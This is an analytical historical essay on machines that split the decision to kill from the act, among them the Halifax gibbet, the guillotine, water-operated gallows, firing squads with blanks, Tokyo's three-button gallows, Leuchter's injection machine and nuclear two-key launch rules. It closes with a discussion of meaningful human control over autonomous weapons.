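# Machines that separate the decision to kill from the hand that acts: execution devices, self-administered death machines and remote weapons

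## What is separated when a machine stands between the decision to kill and the act?

Since at least the sixteenth century, people have built machines that stand between the decision to kill someone and the movement that kills. Some are used for executions, such as the guillotine, or a gallows that drops when the prisoner steps onto it. Others let a person who wishes to die start the process without a doctor doing it for them. Others are weapons, including mines, armed drones, remotely fired guns, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Prison officials, doctors, engineers and soldiers had different reasons for building these machines. For each one, the question is which parts of the killing the machine has taken over and which parts people still perform.

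"Who did it?" is too blunt a question for this purpose. A killing that an institution carries out breaks down into six functions:

1. Deciding: someone chooses that a particular person, or whoever fits a description, is to die. This choice is the lethal decision.
2. Authorising: someone with the standing to do so turns the choice into an order or a permission, such as a sentence or a warrant.
3. Triggering: someone makes the last human movement that sets the killing in motion, by swinging an axe, pressing a button or stepping on a plate. This movement is the triggering act.
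4. Watching: someone sees what is happening to the person, directly or through instruments.
5. Stopping: someone is able to halt the killing, up to some last moment.
6. Answering: someone has to account for the death afterwards, to a court, a superior or the public.

A murderer acting alone holds all six. Institutions rarely arrange matters that way, and they did not do so before they had machines.

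### An axe and a warrant

William, Lord Russell, was beheaded in London on 21 July 1683 with no machinery beyond an axe. He was a leader of the Whigs, who wanted to keep Charles II's Catholic brother off the throne, and the crown accused him of treason in connection with a plot against the king. A jury found him guilty, and the Recorder of London, a judge, sentenced him to hanging, drawing and quartering, which the crown commuted to beheading. The jury, judge and crown left the killing to the London headsman, Jack Ketch, who had no part in the verdict.

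King Charles had the power to stop the execution. John Tillotson, a clergyman who attended Russell on the scaffold, later told a committee of the House of Lords how Russell's friends had tried to persuade the king to use it. They believed Russell was ready to give way on a disputed point of political doctrine, and Tillotson asked Lord Halifax, a member of the king's council, to tell the king. Halifax reported that the king seemed more moved by this than by anything else he had heard. Then Russell told Tillotson that he was not convinced after all, and the execution went ahead.

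Even with an axe, the headsman did not wholly control the stroke. Executioners expected the condemned person to give a signal. At Viscount Stafford's execution in 1680, the executioner raised the axe, lowered it again and explained that he was waiting for the sign. Stafford declined to give one and told him to take his own time. Russell gave no signal either, and Ketch needed several blows. Ketch defended himself in a published "Apologie", quoted in Executed Today's *1683* (2014), an entry on a history blog. He complained that Russell had placed his hands badly, had refused to pull his cap over his eyes and had perhaps moved on seeing the blow come. He also said that somebody had interrupted him while he was taking aim.

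These excuses concern the executioner's workmanship and leave aside whether Russell should have died. Other people had to answer for that. In 1689, after a revolution had brought the Whigs' allies to power, the Lords' committee set out to discover the "Advisers and Prosecutors" of what its terms of reference called Russell's murder, but those terms did not cover the executioner.

Even before machines were involved, then, one person decided on the killing and another carried it out, and each bore the blame for their own part. The important question is how a machine rearranges this division of labour.

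### Where the trigger can go

Designers have mostly moved the triggering act, and they have had four places to put it.

The trigger can pass to the person who dies. A prisoner's own weight may set off a gallows, or a law on assisted dying may require self-administration, in which the person who is to die performs the triggering act. The trigger can also be shared among several people. In a one-of-several trigger, such as a firing squad with a blank round in one of the rifles, several people act and nobody is supposed to know whose act had effect. Under a two-person rule, nothing happens unless both people act, so either can prevent the killing. The trigger can also pass to a distant operator, in the next room or on another continent, or to a mechanism such as a timer, a mine or a piece of software. With a mechanism, somebody still makes a last deliberate movement, by laying the mine or activating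 the weapon, but makes it earlier, perhaps before anyone knows who will die or when.

A mine is usually called victim-activated because the person who steps on it triggers it. A prisoner who steps onto a self-acting gallows also triggers the device, as does a patient who presses a switch in order to die. Their movements may be almost identical, but the patient wants the result, the prisoner submits to it and the person who steps on the mine does not know it is coming. Responsibility therefore depends on what the person at the trigger knew and whether they could have refused, as well as on where the trigger is.

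### The rope at Halifax

The Halifax gibbet, a beheading machine in a Yorkshire cloth town, is an early example of an execution device triggered by a crowd or an animal. By local custom, the town beheaded thieves if four constables valued the stolen goods at thirteen pence halfpenny or more. William Harrison described the procedure in the 1570s, in a chapter that later editions title *Of Sundry Kinds Of Punishment Appointed For Offenders*. A pin held up the blade, and a long rope ran from the pin down into the crowd. Once the prisoner had confessed and laid down his head, every man present took hold of the rope, or stretched out an arm as near to it as he could, "in token that he is willing to see true justice executed". If the prisoner had stolen an ox, a sheep or a horse, the townsmen tied the rope to that animal, or to another of its kind, and drove it off to pull out the pin.

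Harrison was repeating a report he had found and does not claim to have seen any of this. Daniel Defoe, writing in the 1720s, long after the engine was gone, mentions the pin being withdrawn but not a crowd holding the rope. According to guillotine.dk's *The Halifax Gibbet*, a page on a hobbyist's site, the bailiff who kept the axe occasionally acted as executioner. The shared rope may have been the usual practice, an occasional ceremony, or only a story told about Halifax.

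If Harrison's report is right, the rope worked quite differently from a blank round in a firing squad, because the men took part openly. A man with his hand on the rope showed his neighbours that he agreed with the sentence, and so did a man who stretched out his arm but touched nothing, though he added no force. Sharing the act can bind people to a killing as well as shield them from it. Which effect it has depends largely on whether each participant, and everyone looking on, can tell what he did.

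An ox pulls the pin only because a person drives it forward, so that person makes the last human movement. The ox is an intermediary, much as a spring or a relay would be, and the act remains at least partly in human hands.

At Halifax, unusually, the same men carried out several of the other functions. Sixteen local men decided the case without a judge. At the last trial, in April 1650, the jurors put their names to the verdict against Abraham Wilkinson and Anthony Mitchell, who died the same day. According to an account from 1832, the jurors watched from the scaffold, beside the prisoner. Afterwards a coroner would come to the town and require a jury, sometimes made up of the same men, to give a sworn account of the conviction and the death. Defoe says that only the town could reprieve a convicted thief, but a thief could also save himself by getting across the district boundary, about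 five hundred yards away, because officers could not bring him back. The custom ended because the bailiff was warned, after the executions of 1650, that he would have to answer publicly if he used the machine again.

According to legend, a friar invented the Halifax gibbet because the town's clothiers could not bring themselves to act as hangmen. His engine would behead thieves "without the direct intervention of human hands". The story goes back to Thomas Deloney's *Thomas of Reading*, a work of fiction from about 1600, so it is not evidence of why anyone built the gibbet. It does suggest that Deloney's readers could recognise both the wish to have a thief dead and the reluctance to kill him themselves.

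### What the guillotine changed

The guillotine mechanized beheading, but courts still decided who would die, and an executioner still released the blade in front of a crowd. Joseph-Ignace Guillotin, a physician who opposed the death penalty, proposed in October 1789 that France should execute people with a simple mechanism, the same for everyone and less painful than existing methods. Another doctor, Antoine Louis, designed the prototype, and in April 1792 a highwayman, Nicolas Pelletier, became the first person executed with it. Paris also kept the same executioner, Charles-Henri Sanson, who had held the office under Louis XVI and beheaded the former king in 1793.

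With the guillotine, Sanson no longer needed the skill that had failed Ketch. Beheading with an axe depends on the headsman's aim, strength and nerve, and on the prisoner keeping still. The guillotine's frame held the neck in place, and a falling weight drove the cut. The executioner and his assistants still had to handle the prisoner beforehand, but at the moment of death the executioner was operating a release. Almost none of the excuses in the "Apologie" would have worked for him. If the blade failed, suspicion would naturally fall on whoever had built or maintained the machine, so some of the responsibility had also moved to people who need not be present.

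A device can therefore change what the act involves even when the same person still triggers it. Releasing a blade takes less skill than swinging an axe, which makes the job easier to repeat and to give to somebody else. Finding out whether it is also easier to live with requires evidence about the people who do it.

### In the loop, on the loop

People who debate modern weapons divide the same functions using different terms. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), which concerns the US Department of Defense, uses "the loop" as a general term for a decision-making process. A weapon has a human in the loop if it cannot attack until a person approves that attack, and the same person often triggers it. It has a human on the loop if it can attack by itself while a person only supervises and can call off the attack. Wood, of the Hamburg University of Technology, adds off-the-loop systems, which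 select and engage targets with no human input or oversight at the time, and argues that armed forces may permissibly use them.

Such phrases mean little until the speaker says which loop they mean. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military ethics and AI, makes this complaint, pointing out that "loop" can cover anything from high-level strategy to a single task in the middle of an operation. In the Dutch position, as The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* describes it, people can exercise control in a "wider loop" by fixing the criteria for targets in advance. The weapon then selects and engages targets on its own, and nobody has a button marked "Confirm" or "Abort". Critics call this "set and forget" and say it is not the required kind of control. In terms of the six functions, people in the wider loop decide, authorise and activate, but they need not watch the attack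 and may be unable to stop it.

Meaningful human control is the standard that people, not machines alone, must govern the use of lethal force, and more than nominally. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British organisation Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the debate, as a proposed legal requirement for individual attacks. Its proponents deliberately left open what "meaningful" requires. According to Roff and Moyes (2021) in *Meaningful Human Control*, a paper for Article 36, it is still to be negotiated how far a person may be from the act, in distance or time, before human control is lost.

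According to an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, whose author helped develop the arguments for the standard, it was always about processes and rules that people create and govern, and never about direct physical control of the weapon. This contradicts the common reading that a person must pull the trigger for every shot. If the essay is right, whether a person or a mechanism pulls the trigger does not by itself determine whether humans are in control. Ketch, for example, held the axe but had very little control over whether Russell lived.

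### Where the comparison gives out

Describing executions and killings in war in the same terms should not hide the real differences between them. A court has named the condemned prisoner, and everyone present knows who is to die. (The court may still be wrong, as in the case of Russell, whose conviction Parliament reversed in 1689.) In an assisted death, the person who dies has consented and made the decision. In war, often no court has judged the person under attack, and the attacker may not be certain who that person is. The laws of war allow soldiers to attack enemy fighters without any finding of guilt, so the person who fires is not carrying out a verdict.

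At an execution, the decision to kill has been made before anyone approaches the trigger, and the same prisoner dies whether a headsman, a crowd or an ox sets off the blade. In war, it is often only when the weapon is triggered that someone looks at what is there and decides whether it is a target. In those cases, handing the trigger to a machine also hands over part of the decision.

The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* describes such a scenario, in which a strike by an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants. The article argues that public discussion focuses too narrowly on the operator. Developers had designed the weapon, and a campaign planner had authorised its use in that area and approved strikes in remote places. Each had some control, at a different time. The six deaths have no counterpart in Russell's case, because no one had decided at any stage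 that those particular people should die.

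## Why did prisons build gallows that the prisoner set off?

By April 1892 a jury, the courts and Wyoming's acting governor, Amos Barber, had decided that seventeen-year-old Charles Miller would hang. Miller had shot two young men while they slept in a railway cattle car, robbed them, and later given himself up. More than 600 people in Wyoming signed a petition for clemency, but Barber refused it and published his reasons in newspapers around the state. Sheriff Kelley in Cheyenne had to carry out the hanging, and he did not want to.

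### A scaffold for Sheriff Kelley

Kelley took the problem to James Julian, a local architect who had worked on the state capitol. Julian promised him a scaffold that would make Miller his own executioner, according to a later newspaper story quoted in *The Gallows That Hanged Tom Horn*, an article on WyoHistory.org. The article speculates that Julian, a veteran of Shiloh, wanted to spare others the guilt he knew from the Civil War. Julian's own recorded remarks about the gallows are mostly about business. In 1916 he told a reporter that Wyoming had never bought it from him and that he was entitled to revenue from the idea.

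When the prisoner's weight came onto the trap, water began to drain from a container that had been keeping the mechanism in balance. Once enough water had drained, a bolt slid out and the trap fell open without anyone pulling a lever.

About 1,500 people gathered for Miller's execution on 22 April. Kelley put the noose around his neck, led him onto the trap, strapped his ankles, drew a hood over his head and stepped back. While the water ran, Miller complained that the rope was choking him, and Kelley readjusted it. The trap opened 58.5 seconds after Miller stepped onto it. Julian had spared Kelley from having to open the trap, but Kelley had to wait for about a minute beside a boy who could still speak to him.

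Julian shortened the wait to about 35 seconds for the next man to die on his gallows, Tom Horn, a hired gunman convicted of murdering a fourteen-year-old boy. The machine was already eleven years old, contrary to the legend that Julian built it because nobody dared to hang Horn. On 20 November 1903 a deputy sheriff bound Horn, put the noose and hood on him and asked whether he was ready. Horn said yes, and two men lifted him onto the trap. The *Laramie Republican* reported that no one had hanged him and that the machinery had "simply compelled" him "to commit suicide".

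### The carpet at Cañon City

Colorado had a machine of this kind before Wyoming did. In 1886 a crowd of at least fifteen thousand in Denver watched Andrew Green strangle for nearly 23 minutes. Three years later the state moved its executions from the counties to the penitentiary at Cañon City. The warden, J. A. Lamping, objected that hanging people did not fit with reforming them. No one wanted to serve as hangman, according to *Capital Punishment in Colorado* (Radelet, 2003).

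Officials had been reluctant to carry out hangings even before the penitentiary took over the job. In 1885 the sheriff at Saguache "had no stomach" for hanging Marshall Clements, so an unnamed person opened the trap with a rope that ran to the nearby county clerk's office. A county sheriff could improvise because he might never have to hang anyone again. But the penitentiary's staff now had to hang everyone Colorado condemned, including men they had been guarding. This probably explains why a prison, rather than a county, built a permanent machine.

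In the Colorado version, the prisoner stood on a small platform, water drained in the next room, and a falling weight jerked him upwards. James Joyce died on it in January 1891. A year later the *New York Times* credited the invention to George Dudley, a "tender-hearted" deputy warden. It reported that the prison had told him to cut the rope at an earlier execution, and that he devised a machine to do it instead. "His conscience is now serene," the paper added, though Dudley may have felt otherwise. Other accounts credit Lamping or an unnamed convict.

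The builders also wanted a quicker death, but the results were mixed. The historian William King counted only four broken necks in 44 hangings, without giving his source. Radelet found the cause of death for 32 men in newspaper reports. Of these, 22 had broken necks, but most of the men hanged later strangled.

Sources disagree about how often Colorado used the machine. Joyce and a second man, William Davis, had both died on it before the *Times* announced in January 1892 that Dr T. Thatcher Graves would hang himself, so a note on Executed Today is wrong to say that it was developed for Graves and, to the writer's knowledge, never used. Denver Public Library puts the total at 45, which should be treated as an upper limit because it is the number of men Radelet finds the prison hanged between 1890 and 1933. The public never learned the name of the executioner of the first of them, Noverto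 Griego, which suggests that there may have been an executioner. In 1922 the staff hanged Daniel Borich in the boiler room on a hastily built machine, and an account of a hanging in 1924 specifies the "old water type" of gallows, which suggests that there was another type by then. About a dozen uses of the machine before 1897 are well supported, but it is hard to say how many prisoners after that set off the mechanism themselves.

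It is also unclear how much the prisoner knew. *Legal Suicide*, an article preserved in Utah Digital Newspapers, places the machine in Oregon but plainly describes Dudley's. In its account, the platform was hidden under a piece of carpet, and the prisoner stepped onto it "unconscious of what he is doing". Haunted Ohio Books' *Pulling the Plug From the Bucket* reprints a *Denver Post* report from 1901, when the prison was refitting the machine after a four-year abolition of the death penalty. There the prisoner, already hooded and noosed, "is ordered to step forward a few paces" onto a plate, and he neither sees nor hears the mechanism. The *Post* put the usual wait at about a minute, though in 1896 it had reported that the wait could last four minutes.

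### The Board of Charities objects

Connecticut also moved its executions from county jails to a state prison, at Wethersfield, after several hangings were bungled and people kept pestering sheriffs to let them watch. According to *The Automatic Gallows*, Jabez Woodbridge, warden there from 1893 to 1899, saw Colorado's machine on a trip west and had a prisoner, a forger named James Rabbett, make a model. The president of the State Board of Charities noticed the model during an inspection.

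On 7 June 1894 the board wrote to Woodbridge with four complaints, which the Hartford Courant summarised that December. The board thought the machine was less humane than the gallows Connecticut already had, and badly protected against mishaps. It also said that the design allowed the official in charge to evade responsibility, and that the prisoner in effect hanged himself, "thereby adding suicide to his crime of murder". On 4 July the board voted to ask the warden to give up the idea.

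A prisoner who believed in judgment after death had reason to care about the complaint that setting off the gallows was suicide. In 1887 a California newspaper had joked about an Alabama patent for a scaffold that let murderers release the trap by touching a spring. It said that men who went to the gallows claiming to be ready for heaven would lose their place there by setting off the trap. John Cronin, the first man Woodbridge was to hang, spent part of his last day with a vicar-general and two nuns.

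The prison's directors invited two doctors to watch tests of the model. The doctors judged the machine quick and sure. They also said that the prisoner would not be executing himself, because he would not step onto the platform voluntarily or put the noose around his own neck. A law firm advised that the method was legal, and the warden went ahead.

This is a good answer to the charge of suicide, but it makes the complaint about responsibility harder to dismiss. If the prisoner is not doing the killing, somebody else is, and the board had said that the machine was designed so that this person would not have to admit it.

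### Who hanged Tom Horn?

Two men picked Horn up, bound and hooded, and set him down on the trap. They performed the triggering act, which was the last human movement before his death, and Horn contributed only his weight. He was not even compelled to trigger the gallows, since a person who is compelled to do something still does it. In 1912 men lifted Joseph Seng onto the same trap.

Other prisoners did walk, including Miller, whom Kelley led, and the men in Colorado who obeyed the order to step forward. They took those steps themselves, but a hooded man who does not know that the carpet in front of him is a switch has not hanged himself, any more than someone who steps on a mine has chosen to blow himself up.

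The clearest case of self-execution is a prisoner who knows what the trap will do and steps onto it unaided. *Will Execute Himself*, a notice in Utah Digital Newspapers, announced such a hanging in advance. Officials at Lander, Wyoming, were planning a water-operated gallows for James Keefer, who had smiled at the reading of his death warrant and said that he was not afraid to die. Even if a prisoner is forced to step onto the trap, the step is still his act. A cashier who hands over money at gunpoint also acts, though we blame the robber because of the threat.

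Keefer had less control over the outcome than the cashier. If the cashier refuses, the robber may lose his nerve and leave without the money. If Keefer had refused to step forward, the officers could have lifted him, as they lifted Horn, and he would have died a few moments later than planned. By contrast, where a law requires self-administration, nobody may act for a patient who does nothing. So the test of who did the killing is what happens when the person at the trigger declines. A condemned man on Julian's gallows died anyway, and it seems fair to say that the people who guaranteed this result were the ones who killed him.

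Many people helped to hang Horn, and the *Republican* could say that no one did only by counting nothing except the pull on a lever. A jury convicted him, a court sentenced him, and a deputy prepared him. Julian, who had designed the machine, came in person to set the trap for Miller, Horn, Seng and at least three others. Wyoming paid Julian $50 each time he adjusted the gallows and $25 for each execution that he missed. He was proud enough of his work to offer Arizona a version that would hang eleven men at once, and was disappointed when it declined.

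Sparing the staff from pulling the lever may have been a kindness, if that is the part people cannot bear. Neither Kelley nor Dudley seems to have left an account of how he felt afterwards, and later events in Colorado give some reason to doubt that the machine helped. Thomas Tynan, a warden who opposed the death penalty, refused to enter the death chamber on at least two occasions, and in 1916 he stayed in his office until George Quinn was dead. He would have had less reason to keep away if the machine had really made the killing nobody's act. Radelet points out that someone still had to serve as executioner. Prisoners widely disliked one guard, Jack Eeles, for doing so, and he was among those murdered in the prison riot of 1929.

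The staff's role was clearest when the machinery failed. In January 1930, the rope came off its pulleys during the hanging of Edward Ives, who flew up to the ceiling and fell back to the floor, half conscious. He shouted that you could not hang a man twice. The men in the room had to decide whether he was right, and they hanged him again.

### A lever and a dial

Woodbridge's machine hanged Cronin in the early hours of 18 December 1894. A Kansas newspaper, the *Atchison Daily*, described the machine in a report reprinted by Executed Today. It let small shot run out instead of water. After officers secured Cronin in a chair, the executioner signalled to a man at a lever, who started the machine. A dial like a clock face showed how close the release was, and the warden could have stopped the machine at any time with a second lever. The newspaper praised the design as an improvement on Colorado's,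 where the prisoner had been "practically forced to commit suicide", and said that the prisoner at Wethersfield "is not his own executioner".

The *Courant* reports that Rabbett built a second model, which used shot, after the Board of Charities protested, but it does not say that the protests led to the change. The *Atchison Daily* presents the changes as the warden's own idea. Woodbridge's patent, which he applied for two months after Cronin's death, gives a practical reason for preferring shot: it is easier to control.

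The sources also disagree about who started the machine, the point on which the *Atchison Daily* praised it. According to the *Courant*, Cronin's weight on an iron plate opened the valve, and the official's foot on a lever only sped up or slowed down the flow. The patent, reproduced in Google Patents' *Automatic gallows*, is closer to the *Courant*'s account. Pressure on the platform starts the flow, one foot lever shuts it off and another speeds it up. Woodbridge may have changed the design after December, or the Kansas paper may have misunderstood it. The *Courant* printed its description on the day of the execution, so some of it may have come from seeing the machine beforehand. Who started the mechanism that killed Cronin is therefore uncertain, but all three sources describe a dial and an official who could affect the timing.

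The officers' control over the start matters more than the argument over the plate. On Julian's gallows the countdown began as soon as the prisoner was on the trap, whether or not the sheriff had finished, so Kelley had to fasten Miller's ankle straps at what a reporter called lightning speed. With a starting lever, if there was one, the officers could finish their preparations and then choose when to start. Even with the arrangement in the patent, an officer could hold the process back until everyone was ready, so somebody still had to judge when it was time.

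The dial showed the officer how long he had to intervene. Horn's witnesses could only listen to the water and guess how much was left, and in Colorado the water ran in a different room. Without the stop, the dial would have done little more than show the audience the time remaining. Together, the dial and the stop put the warden in a position that Kelley had been trying to escape. He could see the death coming and could prevent it, so if he kept his foot still he was allowing it to happen. Woodbridge seems to have wanted this. His patent describes the apparatus as partly automatic but "wholly under the control of the public officer until the final moment", and it has an attendant hold the knot in place until the weight falls.

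Woodbridge was less willing to let his critics watch. Nine reporters were admitted to the execution, but when the secretary of the Board of Charities asked the evening before to attend in his official capacity, Woodbridge told him that the law made no provision for it. The prison's directors backed the warden.

Nobody used the stop on Cronin. It could have mattered, since he had already had two reprieves, although according to the *Courant* only three to ten seconds passed between the end of the preparations and the fall of the weight. In Wyoming, Kelley had been close enough to adjust the noose during Miller's minute of waiting, so he could presumably have taken it off if a messenger had come from the governor. Julian eventually cut the wait on his gallows to two seconds, which spared later prisoners most of what Miller went through but left no one time to change their mind.

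## Can executioners be kept from knowing which of them killed?

A prison can use a one-of-several trigger to hide which member of its staff carried out an execution. Several people each operate a control, but only one of the controls works. The best-known similar arrangement is the firing squad with a blank round, although there only one shot is harmless and the rest are real.

### One blank among five rifles

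Under a Nevada law of 1911, a condemned man could choose between hanging and shooting. Andriza Mircovich, a miner who had stabbed a man to death in Tonopah, chose to be shot. In August 1912 the warden of the state prison, George Cowing, was trying to find five men to shoot him, but could not. *No One to Shoot Condemned Man at Nevada Prison*, a newspaper report from that month, describes the plan. The riflemen would stand behind black curtains, hidden from everyone else. Four of the rifles would hold ball cartridges and the fifth a blank, and somebody would shuffle them just before handing them out so that no man would know whether he had the blank.

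A single blank creates less doubt than its reputation suggests. With one blank among five rifles, each man has a 4 in 5 chance of having fired a live round, so a squad member who believes he killed nobody is probably wrong. He has another excuse that doesn't depend on the blank, because a man hit by four bullets at the same moment would probably have died even if any one of them had missed.

The doubt created by the 1 in 5 chance of innocence may end when the shooter fires, because he can feel the recoil. A rifle recoils with the same momentum as the bullet and gas it sends forwards. The bullet normally accounts for most of that momentum, so an experienced shooter can usually tell a blank from a live round. A blank may therefore do more to get men to fire than to comfort them afterwards. Utah apparently tried to deal with this when it shot Ronnie Lee Gardner in 2010. One of the five rifles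 reportedly held a wax bullet, which kicks more like a live round than a blank does.

Five states now allow firing squads, according to the Death Penalty Information Center: Idaho, Mississippi, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. Utah gives one shooter a blank. South Carolina, which carried out all three of the country's firing-squad executions in 2025, gives all three of its shooters live rounds, so each of them knows they fired one. Idaho made shooting its primary method on 1 July 2026, according to Hands Off Cain's *USA* (2026). *Idaho constructs remote-controlled firing squad chamber* (Randall, 2026) reports that the state was building a chamber in which nobody holds the rifle. The Trump administration is also reviving the method for federal executions, whose protocols had never included it, according to Fortune (2026).

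The US Army used far more blanks than Cowing had planned to when it executed Nidal Hasan on 5 December 2026. Hasan, a former army psychiatrist, had killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. His execution was the military's first in 65 years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Fort Hood shooter is executed by Army firing squad* (2026). Four members of the squad had live rounds and nine had blanks, and all had volunteered, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Carries Out Lawful Sentence of Condemned Prisoner Nidal Hasan* (2026). Gray (2026), in *How does the US Army carry out a firing Squad Execution?*, describes such squads' procedures as a way to limit each rifleman's responsibility for the fatal shot.

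If nobody told the soldiers which rifles were live, each had a 4 in 13 chance (about 31%) of having fired a live round, so each, unlike a man in a squad of five, could reasonably believe they had probably fired a blank. But the rifles were self-loading, and an ordinary blank often fails to work the action of such a rifle, so some soldiers may have known at once which kind of round they had fired.

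### Three strings at Carson City

Nevada solved Cowing's problem with a machine. On 14 May 1913, Mircovich sat facing three mounted rifles while three guards each cut a string. According to Executed Today, only one string set off the rifles, and only two of the rifles held live rounds. Mircovich died almost instantly, and the state never used the machine again.

The guards' reluctance is well documented, but accounts differ over which warden had to deal with it. *Executions*, a page on the prison's history, says that several guards resigned and Denver Dickerson, a former governor who had become warden, could find no one to do the job. The August 1912 newspaper names Cowing as the warden. According to Executed Today, Cowing resigned in horror when the machine arrived and Dickerson replaced him, so the history page has probably confused the two wardens.

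Each guard had also aimed one of the rifles, and one held a blank so that he might have aimed a harmless one. He had a 1 in 3 chance of having cut the working string and a 2 in 3 chance of having aimed a live rifle. If the two were independent, the chance that he had done neither was 2/3 × 1/3, or 2 in 9. If somebody else had done all the aiming, each guard would have had a 2 in 3 chance of having contributed nothing, so the blank only partly offset the effect of making the guards aim.

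The state took no such precautions for anyone else. Its attorney general, George Thatcher, received an invitation to watch, marked "Not Transferable". According to the Nevada Attorney General's *George B. Thatcher*, the court had chosen him to defend Mircovich a year earlier, when he was a lawyer in private practice.

Nevada gave up shooting in 1921 but kept using strings in its executions. The Nevada State Journal (1948) describes the prison's later execution chamber, where three people each cut a string and only one string had any effect. The purpose was to provide "a degree of uncertainty" about who had carried out the execution. By then the warden, who was in charge of the execution, cut one of the strings alongside two guards, so he shared their doubt.

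### Three buttons in Tokyo

When Japan hangs a prisoner at the Tokyo Detention House, three officers press three buttons at once, and one of the buttons opens the trap. Nobody tells the officers which one, to reduce their distress, according to *The Pressure of Death Row*, an article on Nippon.com. The "button room" was shown on television in August 2010, when the justice ministry let the media in, according to Arab News' *Japan opens up 'sterile' gallows to media* (2010). The working button presumably feels the same as the others, so each officer knows only that there is a 1 in 3 chance he opened the trap.

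The buttons obscure who performed only one of the many tasks in an execution. The security force that carries out executions has about fifteen officers, who also take the prisoners to exercise and bathe. On the day of an execution, officers bring the prisoner from his cell, handcuff him, put a bag over his head and place the noose around his neck. Afterwards they remove the noose, wash and dress the body and lay it in the coffin. The officer who placed the noose knows he did so, however the buttons are arranged. One officer told the article's interviewer that a hanging "haunts our dreams for years to come", though the article does not say whether he had pressed a button.

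The officers aren't told which of the three buttons opens the trap, but an electrician could presumably find out. The officers stay in doubt only as long as nobody checks, or at least nobody tells them the answer.

### Leuchter's two switches

Fred Leuchter, who ran a company that designed and made execution equipment, tried to leave no record of which executioner had started the process. *Death by Lethal Injection* (Leuchter, 1988), part of a manual for the state of Missouri, describes a machine that two executioners start by pressing switches at the same time. A circuit picks one of them at random to control the machine, so each executioner has a 1 in 2 chance of having started the process. The circuit does not keep the choice in memory, so nobody, including Leuchter, can look it up afterwards.

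That holds only while the main system works. The manual provides two back-up systems. With either of them, only one of the two executioners' controls has effect, as before, but the person who prepares the machine decides which. The executioners might still not know which of them killed, but that person would.

Neither executioner could be sure that he had started the machine, and the company that built it says in its disclaimer that it "assumes no liability for the intended or actual use of this device".

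Missouri used Leuchter's machine, and Illinois used it in 1990. Accounts of his business also list Delaware and New Jersey as buyers, though New Jersey never executed anyone with it. In 1990 it came out that Leuchter had no formal engineering qualifications. By then he was also notorious for falsely claiming that the Holocaust could not have taken place.

States that had bought the machine went back to doing its work by hand. The usual explanation is that they feared a mechanical failure, which the manual had described as unlikely. The scandal about Leuchter probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much it mattered in any one state.

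### What one refusal achieves

Suppose one person refuses to act and the others carry on. On Leuchter's machine, the refusal has a 1/2 probability of stopping the killing, because it works only if the circuit has picked the person who refuses. This assumes that the circuit chooses without regard to who has pressed, as the manual's wording suggests. In Tokyo the probability is 1/3. In a firing squad with four live rifles out of five, one refusal does not stop the killing, because at least three live rifles remain. Under a two-person rule, which requires both people to act, one refusal always stops it.

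| Design | Chance that a given person's act had effect | Chance that one refusal stops the killing |
|---|---|---|
| Five rifles, one blank | 4 in 5 | none |
| Army squad of 2026, four live rifles among thirteen | 4 in 13 | none |
| Nevada's three strings | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Japan's three buttons | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Leuchter's two switches | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Two-person rule | certain | certain |

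The two columns agree for the strings, the buttons and the switches because only one of each is live. The chance that an officer's press killed the prisoner is the chance that his switch was the live one, and so is the chance that his refusal would have saved the prisoner. If a prison installed ten buttons, both chances would fall to 1 in 10. With a single live switch, a designer cannot give each officer more doubt without reducing his power to prevent the death by the same amount.

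By this measure, a firing squad serves its members poorly. A man in a squad of five has probably fired a live round, yet he could not have stopped the execution by lowering his rifle. At Fort Hood, even if ten of the thirteen squad members had refused to fire, there would still have been a 71% chance that at least one of the remaining three had a live round.

An operator who refuses may not stop the execution, and if it goes ahead, his colleagues have less doubt about whether they killed the prisoner. If one of Leuchter's two executioners refuses and the machine starts anyway, the other knows that he started it. In Tokyo, if one of the three officers refuses and the hanging still happens, the chance that each of the other two caused it rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Guards in a close-knit group could therefore have a strong reason to press the button.

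A successful refusal may only delay the execution, since officials can order another attempt. If Leuchter's circuit chose afresh each time, a lone refuser would have a 1/4 chance of stopping two attempts and a 1/8 chance of stopping three. Replacing him would be simpler still. Officials can work around an officer who refuses to press a button almost as easily as a prisoner who refuses to step onto Julian's gallows.

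### Two keys

Armed forces use two people for the opposite purpose when they handle nuclear weapons. Under the American two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or certain of its components, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. Launches follow the same principle. In a control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to work them all, so that crew cannot launch if either officer does nothing.

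In engineering terms, the missile officers' switches are joined by "and" because both must turn, while a firing squad's live rifles are joined by "or" because any one of them may be enough to kill. The choice reflects what each institution fears most. A missile force fears a launch that nobody ordered, so it lets one person's doubts or common sense prevent it. A prison with a warrant and a date fears that the execution will not take place because somebody cannot face it.

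If a launch requires both missile officers to turn their keys, either can prevent it by refusing. After a launch, each therefore knows that it would not have happened without him. No arrangement could give an officer a refusal that always works and also let him believe afterwards that his own act might have made no difference.

The rule protects against a rogue officer much better than against a bad order, because the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him. The air force gives each officer the physical means to refuse, but it does not want officers who might refuse a valid order. If one crew refused, another could launch the same missiles, so an officer's refusal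 is certain to prevent a launch only from that officer's own control centre.

### The missing record

Leuchter's circuit erased only the information about which of two switches had taken effect. Missouri could still know who had signed the warrant, who had given the order and which two people had pressed the switches. But for those two people, the missing fact might matter more than all the others. Erasing it would protect them better than keeping a secret record, because a court or a journalist might eventually obtain the record, and until then the two would know that an answer existed.

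The loss becomes serious when something goes wrong. One executioner might press before the order, or the machine might start when only one of them had pressed. The circuit might always favour the left switch instead of choosing at random. An investigator would want to know which switch had controlled the machine. Without a record, the state would have to rely on the designer's assurance that the machine worked as described, and Missouri's designer was not a qualified engineer.

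Some of this evidence could be kept without revealing which executioner killed. A log could record when each executioner pressed but not whose press counted, and an independent engineer could test the circuit beforehand. It is harder to see how an investigator could handle a case in which the two executioners behaved differently, because he would need to know whose press counted, and that information has been erased.

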